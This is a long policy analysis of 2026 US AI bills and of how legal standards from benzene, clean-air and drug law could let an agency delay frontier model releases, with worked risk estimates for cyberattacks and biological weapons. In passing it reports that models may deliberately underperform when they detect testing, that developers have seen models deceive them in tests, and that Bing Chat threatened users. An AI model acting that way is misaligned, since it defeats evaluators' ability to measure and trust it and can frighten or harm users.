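Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. Negotiators want a Senate draft to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

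A duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions, so it would probably make cost relevant, as "unreasonable risk" usually does. If the final text let officials block "unsafe" models without defining "unsafe", developers could cite Justice Stevens's reading of "safe" in the Benzene case.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A single national rule would spare developers from tracking different state laws. But California, New York and Illinois are setting up the incident reporting that a federal agency would need to prove a model dangerous. If Congress overrode those reporting requirements without replacing them, it could give an agency the power to block models while removing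 much of the evidence needed to justify blocking them.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by late November. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, but the White House may resist one.

### Amodei's proposal

In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive on November 30, outlined what Congress might enact. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI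 systems develop their own successors, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. He also argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models. If he is right, an agency judging a model would also have to judge the developer's precautions.

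Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). The charge seems partly fair for the audits and resident evaluators, whose costs would weigh more on smaller rivals. It seems less so for the waiting period, which would first delay whichever company had the strongest model. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Conner's proposal overlaps with Amodei's on the central power. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

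None of Amodei's five principles includes a legal trigger. The assessments, audits and evaluators would not need one, and neither do most duties in the state laws. The waiting period could also work without a finding of danger if Congress defined "much stronger", for example by a benchmark score. The power to block training needs a standard, and an endangerment standard would best fit Amodei's concern about future systems. A significant-risk test would fit badly, because officials would have to block a training run before there was a finished model to test.

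## 2024 to 2026: whether AI risk can be estimated as chemical risk is

An agency that had to show a significant risk before restricting an AI model would need some estimate of the harm the model was likely to cause. Agencies estimate chemical risks through hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterization. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make similar estimates for frontier models. They have made the most progress on cyberattacks, because they can start from real losses.

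### A hazard without a dose

The nearest AI equivalent of hazard identification is a capability test, which shows whether a model can do something dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. Newer models have since replaced both.

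This evidence is better than an animal experiment in one respect, because testers can study the model the public will use. But the simulation gives every model the same way into the network, whereas a real attacker has to find one.

The dose-response step is harder to copy. A part per million of benzene means the same thing in every factory, but AI has no comparable agreed unit. The computation used to train a model is easy to measure, which makes it a convenient cutoff for the state laws. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, because it predicts a model's capabilities only roughly and because other factors also affect the harm. Capability is a closer proxy, but different tests measure different skills on different scales. Access also matters, since a dangerous model does less harm if few people can use it.

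The network test has produced something like a dose-response curve. Models do steadily better as testers let them use more computation on the attack, gaining up to 59% when the limit rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The gains had not leveled off at the highest limit tested. But the curve tracks progress through a test, and nobody has measured how real harm rises with that progress.

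Exposure depends on who can access a model, how well its safeguards hold, and what attackers do when a safeguard stops them. Workers don't try to increase their exposure to benzene, but a blocked hacker may open a new account, reword the request or switch to another model. Defenders adapt too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current models of AI risk assume a fixed attack against a fixed defense.

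Risk characterization is also harder for AI. Researchers could check their benzene estimates against death records. The AI disasters that worry people most might happen once or never, so there is no count of deaths at high exposure from which to estimate the risk at lower exposure.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out an early answer to these problems. They distinguished a capability threshold, such as "the model can do X", from a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and severe a harm may be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and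 one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

The limits Koessler and colleagues found give an AI regulator little to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits ranged from a yearly chance of one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help choose which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then rely mainly on capability tests. This approach keeps the focus on harm without making each decision depend on an unreliable risk estimate. Setting the limit first also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A company could still adjust the estimate. To make that harder, they suggested having different assessors judge different steps of an attack, so that no one controls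 the total.

Estimating risk would also require information that no single party holds. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on attackers and society's weak points.

Most developers have adopted capability thresholds without estimating the underlying risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that such thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect its likelihood. An agency with OSHA's burden of proof would have to show more than that harm is possible.

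### Splitting an attack into steps

SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, has developed the most detailed method for estimating likelihood. The method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), starts with scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack method. In cybersecurity there were 560 possible combinations, and the researchers chose a small set to represent them. For each scenario they assume the attackers have no help from AI and estimate four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected annual harm.

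They then link these estimates to a capability test. Experts take a task from the test, assume a model can solve it and every easier task, and estimate what each of the four numbers would be if attackers had that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The result is a curve relating test performance to real-world risk, similar to a dose-response curve except that all its points come from expert judgment.

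Each expert also gives a lowest and highest plausible value. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and multiplies them to show how uncertain the total is.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine accepted, and they gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses, which could require 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts.

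The human and simulated experts mostly agreed about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average, but they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers. The human estimates of the total increase in risk from AI were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated ones. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

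In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected losses. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, it appeared to reduce them. Murray and colleagues suspect that the method partly caused these apparent reductions. The estimates without AI included a small chance of enormous losses, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI, so the average fell even where they expected little change. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

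### A small model in deaths

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose ten people or groups a year try to kill others with a homemade chemical weapon. To succeed, they must plan the attack, get the materials, make the weapon and release it. Their chances of completing each step, if they completed the earlier ones, are 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%, respectively. The chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If a successful attack kills 200 people, the expected toll is 10 × 0.005 × 200, or 10 deaths a year.

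Now suppose that a new AI model raises the chance of success in planning to 80% and in making the weapon to 12.5%, which brings the overall chance to 1%. It also leads two more people a year to try. Expected deaths rise to 12 × 0.01 × 200, or 24 a year, which is 14 more than without the model. Ten of these come from the original attackers succeeding more often, and four from the two additional attackers.

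Because the chances of success at each step are multiplied, help with only one step has a limited effect. Perfect help with planning, for example, could at most double the overall chance of success if the other steps stayed as hard as before.

Nobody would know these inputs precisely. The table keeps the ten attempts and 0.5% success rate without the model, and varies the rest.

| | Low | Central | High |
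|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year with the model | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.6% | 1% | 3% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths a year without the model | 2.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Expected deaths a year with the model | 3 | 24 | 600 |
| Added deaths a year | 0.5 | 14 | 550 |

The highest estimate is 1,100 times the lowest. That range overstates the uncertainty if the inputs vary independently, because they would rarely all be high or all be low together. But the inputs are probably linked because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

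Experience would correct the estimate only slowly. In the central case, the chance of a decade with no successful attack would be about 60% without the model and about 30% with it, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the model was harmless.

### $67.9 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues estimated cyber losses in dollars instead of deaths. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in damage per success, which comes to $100 billion a year. They assumed that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if anyone could buy access to it, would increase attempts by 10% and that 60% of the additional attempts would succeed. The extra damage would be 5,000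 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

The total for all ten kinds of attack was $67.9 billion a year. Multiplying this total by an exposure factor then adjusted it for different ways of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Exposure, compared with public access | Added losses a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
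| Anyone can buy access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can buy access, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The exposure factors that make the release decision look easy are the researchers' own guesses. The estimate implies that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep added losses below $1 billion a year. No company has shown that its customer checks and filters do that. The $1 billion figure also allows only a rough comparison with the state laws, because they count damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from many smaller crimes, such as phishing.

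Some of the omissions make the total too high. The calculation gives defenders no benefit from AI, although about 73% of the total comes from common crimes that they can also use AI to prevent. Anterola and colleagues calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if better defenses cancelled that share. The total is too low in another respect, because it includes only additional attacks. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the damage to large companies would rise by another $20 billion.

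The 60% success rate, which comes from the simulated network attack, is another weak point. Anterola and colleagues also estimated this rate by multiplying the chances of success at each step, using figures from the SaferAI work, and got 8.4%. They do not resolve the sevenfold gap. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, which assumes a 50% success rate for attackers without AI, because it would mean that using AI makes attackers much less successful.

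They therefore propose stricter safeguards once a model can complete the entire simulated attack under a fixed computing budget, with the number of trials set in advance, regardless of the dollar estimate. They use the risk estimate to explain why the capability matters and the test to decide when to act, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended.

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues use a trigger based on the rate of progress, not an estimate of harm. It is met when progress runs at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling.

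### Why biological weapons get no number

The same method is hard to complete for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection. AI tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information, where models already do well. On one virology test, leading models score about 52% and human experts 22%. There are few good tests for the stages that depend on laboratory skill and physical materials.

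Trials that cover more of the process give less clear results. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their written protocols as people without it, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the differences may be due to chance, and a model may deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

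Because the probabilities of the stages multiply, better information may change the overall probability little while the laboratory work stays difficult. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because some stages offer several routes and an attacker needs only one to work. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance, there is a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. AI tools and laboratory automation may also be making the practical stages easier.

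Researchers can compare at least some of their assumptions about cyberattacks with recorded losses, but there have been almost no modern attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed the full chain of steps succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues declined to produce a figure. They identified the missing evidence as expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, made with a method that several companies accept.

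### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

The worked example measured the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues prefer this measure when AI worsens an existing danger, and want it expressed as an absolute amount. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The answer also depends on whether "without it" means without any AI or without only the new model. In the example, expected deaths were 10 a year without AI and 24 with the new model. Suppose that rival models already on the market had raised the total to 22. The new model then adds 14 deaths a year compared with no AI, but only 2 compared with the existing market. A regulator that blocked models adding more than 5 deaths a year would block it under the first comparison and allow it under the second. If ten more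 companies then released models that each added 2, all ten would pass under the second comparison, and expected deaths would reach 44 a year.

Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed. They found that developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models or their competitors' models. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Another company compares its model with other public research or tools and does not define the "material uplift" it requires, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

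The sensible baseline depends on what the regulator can change. In the example, an order against one company would prevent only 2 deaths a year, because users could turn to its rivals. A rule for every developer could prevent up to 14, so a world without AI is a more sensible baseline for that rule. Anthropic's complaint in June, that rival models could do what Fable 5 did, would therefore be a weak objection to a rule that applied to every developer.

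As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will get harder to compare their performance with what it would have been without AI. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may then have to rely on trials in which some volunteers use AI and others do not.

### What nuclear engineers do instead

Nuclear safety has a method for estimating the chance of an accident without a dose-response curve or a record of disasters. Its first large use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Engineers use event trees to trace what might follow from a fault, and fault trees to work back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

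Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and that the main and backup pumps each fail 1 time in 100 when needed. If the pumps fail independently, a break followed by the failure of both pumps will happen about once in 10 million years. Engineers can estimate this without having seen the accident because they can test pumps. But if a flood disabled both pumps after 1 break in 1,000, the accident would be about 11 times as likely as estimated. Estimating how many cancers the released radiation would cause would still require a dose-response curve.

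The SaferAI models draw heavily on this approach, and its weaknesses are worse for AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a pump fails, but a general-purpose model can fail or help an attacker in ways nobody listed. The same model may also help with every step of an attack, so the steps' chances of success may be linked, much as one flood disables both pumps. A calculation with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be linked, and most AI risk models treat the inputs as independent. Loss of control is especially difficult to model because there are no historical cases from which to list the ways it could happen.

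Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Two models might produce different estimates of the total damage but still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most. That would help a regulator choose among safeguards, though a statute with a numerical trigger would still require a figure.

### Whether a court could rely on the estimates

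The case against using these estimates in court is strong. Researchers cannot check them against the catastrophes they are meant to predict, and human and simulated experts can disagree by more than a factor of ten. Anterola and colleagues chose their ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. A judge who followed the Eleventh Circuit's 1992 decision, which threw out OSHA's limits for 428 substances, would want separate evidence for each figure.

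Defenders can reply that cancer estimates also depend on assumptions nobody can test. Two reasonable models of the same chemical can give risk estimates that differ a hundredfold at low doses. OSHA's estimate of the risk from benzene was about 190 times the industry's, and OSHA's second benzene limit still took effect. If courts required more certainty than toxicology can provide, OSHA could regulate very few carcinogens.

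The reply works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. OSHA's calculations started from leukemia deaths among workers, so the uncertainty lay in extending the results to lower doses. Cyber estimates can also start from recorded losses, though these are a looser basis, while biological estimates have no deaths to start from.

Most of these models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so workshop participants thought many of them were, in effect, lower bounds on the risk. This would be a serious problem for a developer that had to prove its model safe, but an agency that had to prove the risk was above a threshold could succeed with a lower bound, provided the estimates for the included scenarios were not too high.

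For biological weapons and loss of control, an agency would probably have to rely on expert opinion without a number. Justice Powell would have allowed that in 1980 if the best available methods could not produce a reasonable estimate. The agency would still have to show that it had tried those methods, so even a failed attempt could help its case.

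## What each legal trigger would require of a binding AI rule

Suppose Congress let a federal agency delay the release of a frontier model for up to 90 days at a time. This restriction would be binding, though milder than Amodei's proposal to let the government block training. Whether the agency could impose a delay would depend on the trigger in the law and on how the agency measured the danger.

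### One hazard, several measures

In a hypothetical case, releasing a new model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use it to make a pathogen that kills a million Americans. The developer could remove the danger by delaying the release to add safeguards, and no rival model offers the same help in making the pathogen.

An attack that would kill 1,000,000 people and has a 0.0001 chance of happening each year has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Across 340 million people, each person's risk is about 1 in 3.4 million a year, or 1.3 in 100,000 over a 45-year working life. That is about 75 times smaller than the 1 in 1,000 working-life risk that OSHA treats as clearly significant. Yet the chance that the attack happens during those 45 years is about 1 in 220.

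The hazard looks much larger by other measures. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year for any event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the hazard exceeds that limit a thousandfold.

| Measure | Invented hazard | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's risk over 45 years | 1.3 in 100,000 | OSHA's benchmark, 1 in 1,000 | 75 times below |
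| One person's risk over 75 years | 2.2 in 100,000 | FDA's 1986 cutoff for trivial risks, 1 in a million | 22 times above |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | Industry's estimate for benzene, one every three years | 300 times above |
| Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 | Buhl and colleagues' illustration, 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times above |

The result also depends on how many people share the risk. If everyone knew that the attack would strike one city of four million people, each resident's risk over 45 years would be about 1.1 in 1,000, just above OSHA's benchmark, but the expected number of deaths would be the same. Individual risk is a sensible measure for a factory, where a few people bear a danger that others escape, but it gives very little weight to a disaster that could strike anyone.

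### Significant risk

A trigger copied from the Benzene case would require the agency to show by substantial evidence that releasing the model more likely than not poses a significant risk of serious harm, and that a delay would reduce that risk.

An AI agency could choose a benchmark based on expected deaths instead of using OSHA's, if it explained why. OSHA's benchmark is one agency's policy, and Justice Stevens thought that deciding which risks are significant was largely a policy judgment. OSHA itself suggested in 1987 that a risk approaching six in a million could be significant, and the invented hazard poses more than twice that risk.

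Proving that the risk exists would be harder. The 1-in-10,000 figure might be an average of conflicting views. Suppose experts see a 10% chance that the model can guide a novice to a working pathogen and a 90% chance that it adds no risk. If it can, the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. The average is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, so release would cause 100 expected deaths a year. But the model is more likely than not harmless, so the agency would lose on a literal reading of the test.

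As of late 2026, the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. An agency could probably use this evidence, together with recorded losses, to make the finding if its statute counted financial harm.

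Gonzalez (2026) reported in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* that Anthropic admitted "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop biological weapons. This is evidence that people are trying, but little evidence of how often they would succeed.

The agency would also have to work fast. OSHA has often taken years to regulate a single substance, while a developer may finish a model only weeks before release. Justice Powell's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case suggests a way to save time. He did not rule out basing the required findings partly on general policies that an agency had properly adopted. An AI agency could decide in advance, with public comment, which test results show a significant risk, and then apply that policy to each model. No other justice joined Powell's opinion, and the agency would still need evidence linking the tests to real harm.

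OSHA's benzene rule also banned skin contact with the liquid, although studies disagreed on whether benzene passes through skin. The Fifth Circuit struck down the ban partly because an expert had testified that a simple test could settle the question. Stevens rejected the ban for lack of a significant-risk finding, but he added that the Fifth Circuit might have been right about the test. An agency that delayed a model without running an available test would invite the same objection, so it would need access to the model before release.

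### Reasonably anticipated endangerment

Under the Clean Air Act's wording, the agency would still have to make the finding, but it would only have to judge that release may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public. *Ethyl* lets an agency weigh probability and severity together. On that approach, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 deaths, and few people would object to regulating the second.

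The 90% chance that the model is harmless would not defeat this finding, though it might under the Benzene test. The main legal obstacle would be Judge Wright's warning that the formula must stay within "reasonable limits". The agency would have to explain why a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year is not too remote. It could point out that the chance over a working life is 1 in 220.

Current evidence would very probably support an endangerment finding for cyberattacks. It would probably support one for biological weapons too, since companies have said they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop them. A finding for loss of control is less certain. Developers have seen models deceive them in tests, but a court would want the agency to explain how that behavior could lead to injuries outside the laboratory.

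The finding would be harder to make if several companies' models contributed to the same danger. Under EPA's 2009 approach to greenhouse gases, an agency could act against each company that added to the danger. Under EPA's 2026 approach, which depends on whether each source is dangerous by itself, the agency might be unable to act against any of them. If the courts accept EPA's new reading, AI developers could argue that the same words in an AI statute have the same meaning.

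### Unreasonable risk, with cost counted

A cost test requires the agency to compare the danger with the benefits lost to the delay. Federal agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death, recently above $10 million. At $13 million per death, preventing 100 expected deaths a year is worth $1.3 billion a year.

Suppose the new model would be worth $8 billion a year more to its users and its developer than the model it replaces. A 90-day delay would then cost about $2 billion. If the new safeguards protect the public for the two years that the model stays in use, the benefit is $2.6 billion and the delay is worthwhile. If the model stays in use for only one year, the delay costs more than it saves. If the developer does nothing with the 90 days, the delay only postpones the danger, and the benefit is about 25 expected deaths avoided, valued at roughly $320 million.

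The probability matters even more. Suppose three equally credible experts put the yearly chance of the attack at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The middle estimate implies 100 expected deaths a year. The average implies 370, valued at $4.8 billion, because the highest estimate dominates it. If the benefit lasted one year, an agency would reject the delay using the middle estimate but approve it using the average.

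The calculation also treats a million deaths at once as no worse than a million separate ones, although a disaster of that size would overwhelm hospitals and damage the economy. An agency could add those losses but would have to estimate them too.

The statute would determine how much of this a court demanded. Under the version of the chemicals law that the Fifth Circuit applied to asbestos, the agency would also have to show why milder measures, such as filters or restricted access, were inadequate. Under the looser approach in *Michigan*, it could weigh harms it could not express in dollars. The current chemicals law excludes cost from the finding, but EPA's usual benchmark for workers' cancer risk, 1 in 10,000, is still about eight times the risk to each person in the example.

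Cyberattacks are the only AI hazard for which the agency could now estimate a rule's benefit in dollars, and those estimates vary about tenfold. It has no defensible figure for biological weapons to weigh against the cost of delay, so a court that required one would probably side with the developer.

### Making the developer show safety first

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* (2011) provides that nobody may sell a new drug in interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect. Under eCFR regulations, FDA may refuse approval if the company's tests were inadequate, the results do not show that the drug is safe, or there is too little information to tell. FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous, so a gap in the evidence that would defeat an OSHA rule can instead keep a drug off the market.

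Congress adopted this approach after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. The drug, a liquid form of the strep treatment sulfanilamide, contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company had tested its flavor, appearance and fragrance before selling it, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts. The 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave FDA only 60 days to turn a drug down. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs worked.

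An AI developer under this kind of law might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. If the developer accepted the 1 in 10,000 estimate, its system would exceed Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit by a factor of 1,000.

A developer with a harmless model could also fail. Nobody can confirm a risk of 1 in 10 million a year by watching for accidents, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million accident-free years. The developer would instead have to argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and that argument gets weaker as models improve. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

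The law's strictness would therefore depend on what the regulator accepted as proof. FDA approves drugs after trials that are usually too small to detect very rare harms, then watches for those harms once the drugs are on sale. An AI regulator could make a similar compromise, but a rare side effect usually harms patients one at a time, while the rare event in the AI example kills a million people at once.

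*Certified Safe* proposes an approval system that would begin before training. The regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to check each one. It also identifies serious obstacles. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for release, and a company might use an unapproved model internally.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing requirements in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that requiring approval would be constitutional, citing the regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. None of those comparisons establishes whether the First Amendment protects a model's output.

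The table gives a rough judgment of how each trigger would apply to a powerful model in December 2026, if the agency wanted to delay its release.

| Trigger | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant risk | Probably met, if the law counts financial loss | Doubtful; the agency would rely on expert opinion | Very unlikely |
| Reasonably anticipated endangerment | Very probably met | Probably met | Uncertain |
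| Unreasonable risk, with cost | Possibly met | Unlikely if a court requires numbers | Very unlikely |
| Developer must show safety | Developer would struggle to justify wide release without strong safeguards | Developer of a leading model would struggle | Depends on what the regulator accepts as proof |

### The dispute over evidence

In 2024 and 2025, researchers and investors argued over how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote in a 2024 statement, posted by Stanford RegLab, that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They also wanted more transparency from developers and better monitoring after release. By 2025, Bommasani and many of the same researchers were also recommending that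 governments agree in advance on which findings would lead to which rules, something that people who disagree about the danger might still be able to agree on.

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argued that governments should go beyond existing computer laws only once they understand AI's marginal risk. Casado is a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He recalled that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models later reached the market with little effect on security. In his view, fears that fake videos would swing the 2024 presidential election had not come true either.

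The best argument for waiting to restrict a model is that a mistaken restriction can kill people too. If the delayed model would also have helped doctors prevent 400 deaths a year, a 90-day delay would lead to about 100 additional deaths, four times as many as it would prevent if it only postponed the attack risk. Nobody could identify those 100 people, so officials would face little pressure to count them.

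Restrictions also give power to officials and established companies. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected expression. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* argues that groups campaigning for public protection often help incumbents keep smaller rivals out. A low evidentiary threshold would make both problems worse, because officials could use their power more often and with less explanation.

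Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favors delay, because companies decide what to disclose and much of the evidence will never appear on its own. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

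They add that a clean record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. In the invented example, the chance of ten years without an attack is 99.9%, so regulators would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the estimate was right.

The harm might also be irreversible. Congress changed the law after the sulfanilamide poisonings killed about 100 people. A country that waited for a similar disaster with engineered pathogens before acting might lose a million. A mistaken 90-day delay is temporary, but any deaths it causes by holding back a better treatment are also irreversible.

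Casper and colleagues and Bommasani's group disagree less than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think the same limited understanding is a reason to adopt process rules, such as duties to assess risks and report incidents. Bommasani's group also reserved its high standard for policies that commit a government heavily.

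A 90-day delay falls between those categories, since it limits what a developer may do but is temporary. It seems reasonable to require less evidence for a delay than for a ban, and more evidence to renew the delay than to impose it.

Casado's claim that the discussion rested on hypotheticals now looks wrong for cyberattacks. His demand to know the marginal risk first is still hard to meet for biological weapons, but partly because developers hold much of the information needed to estimate it.

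### Whether the Benzene case supports waiting

An AI company could cite the Benzene case as a reason to wait for proof of harm. OSHA had evidence that benzene kills people at high doses and still lost, because it had not shown a significant risk at the doses workers breathed. The company could argue that test results are like the high doses, since they come from artificial conditions.

But Stevens said explicitly that OSHA did not have to wait for deaths, and he let it make conservative assumptions that had reputable scientific support. An AI agency with the same freedom could assume, if enough experts agreed, that a model which solves the planning stages of an attack would help a real attacker. That assumption might be enough to turn the 10% chance in the example into a finding of significant risk.

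Only three justices endorsed this allowance, and Stevens tied it partly to the instruction in OSHA's statute to use the "best available evidence". An AI agency would be legally safer if Congress gave it the same instruction. The assumption about planning would also face strong opposition from the many specialists who think laboratory skill is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

Stevens also let OSHA monitor workers exposed to less than the limit, citing an appeals court ruling that had upheld medical examinations for workers exposed to any amount of asbestos. He assumed OSHA had already made a valid finding of significant risk and set a limit. The cottonseed rule of 1985 required medical examinations even though the Secretary of Labor had not found a significant risk and so had set no dust limit for the mills. According to the Justice Department, the medical experts wanted the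 examinations partly to gather evidence for an accurate estimate of the risk. The D.C. Circuit upheld the examination requirement in 1987.

The Benzene line of cases therefore gives some support for delaying restrictions, but very little for delaying the gathering of evidence. In the AI example, monitoring without a restriction would still leave 100 expected deaths each year.

### Disclosure as monitoring

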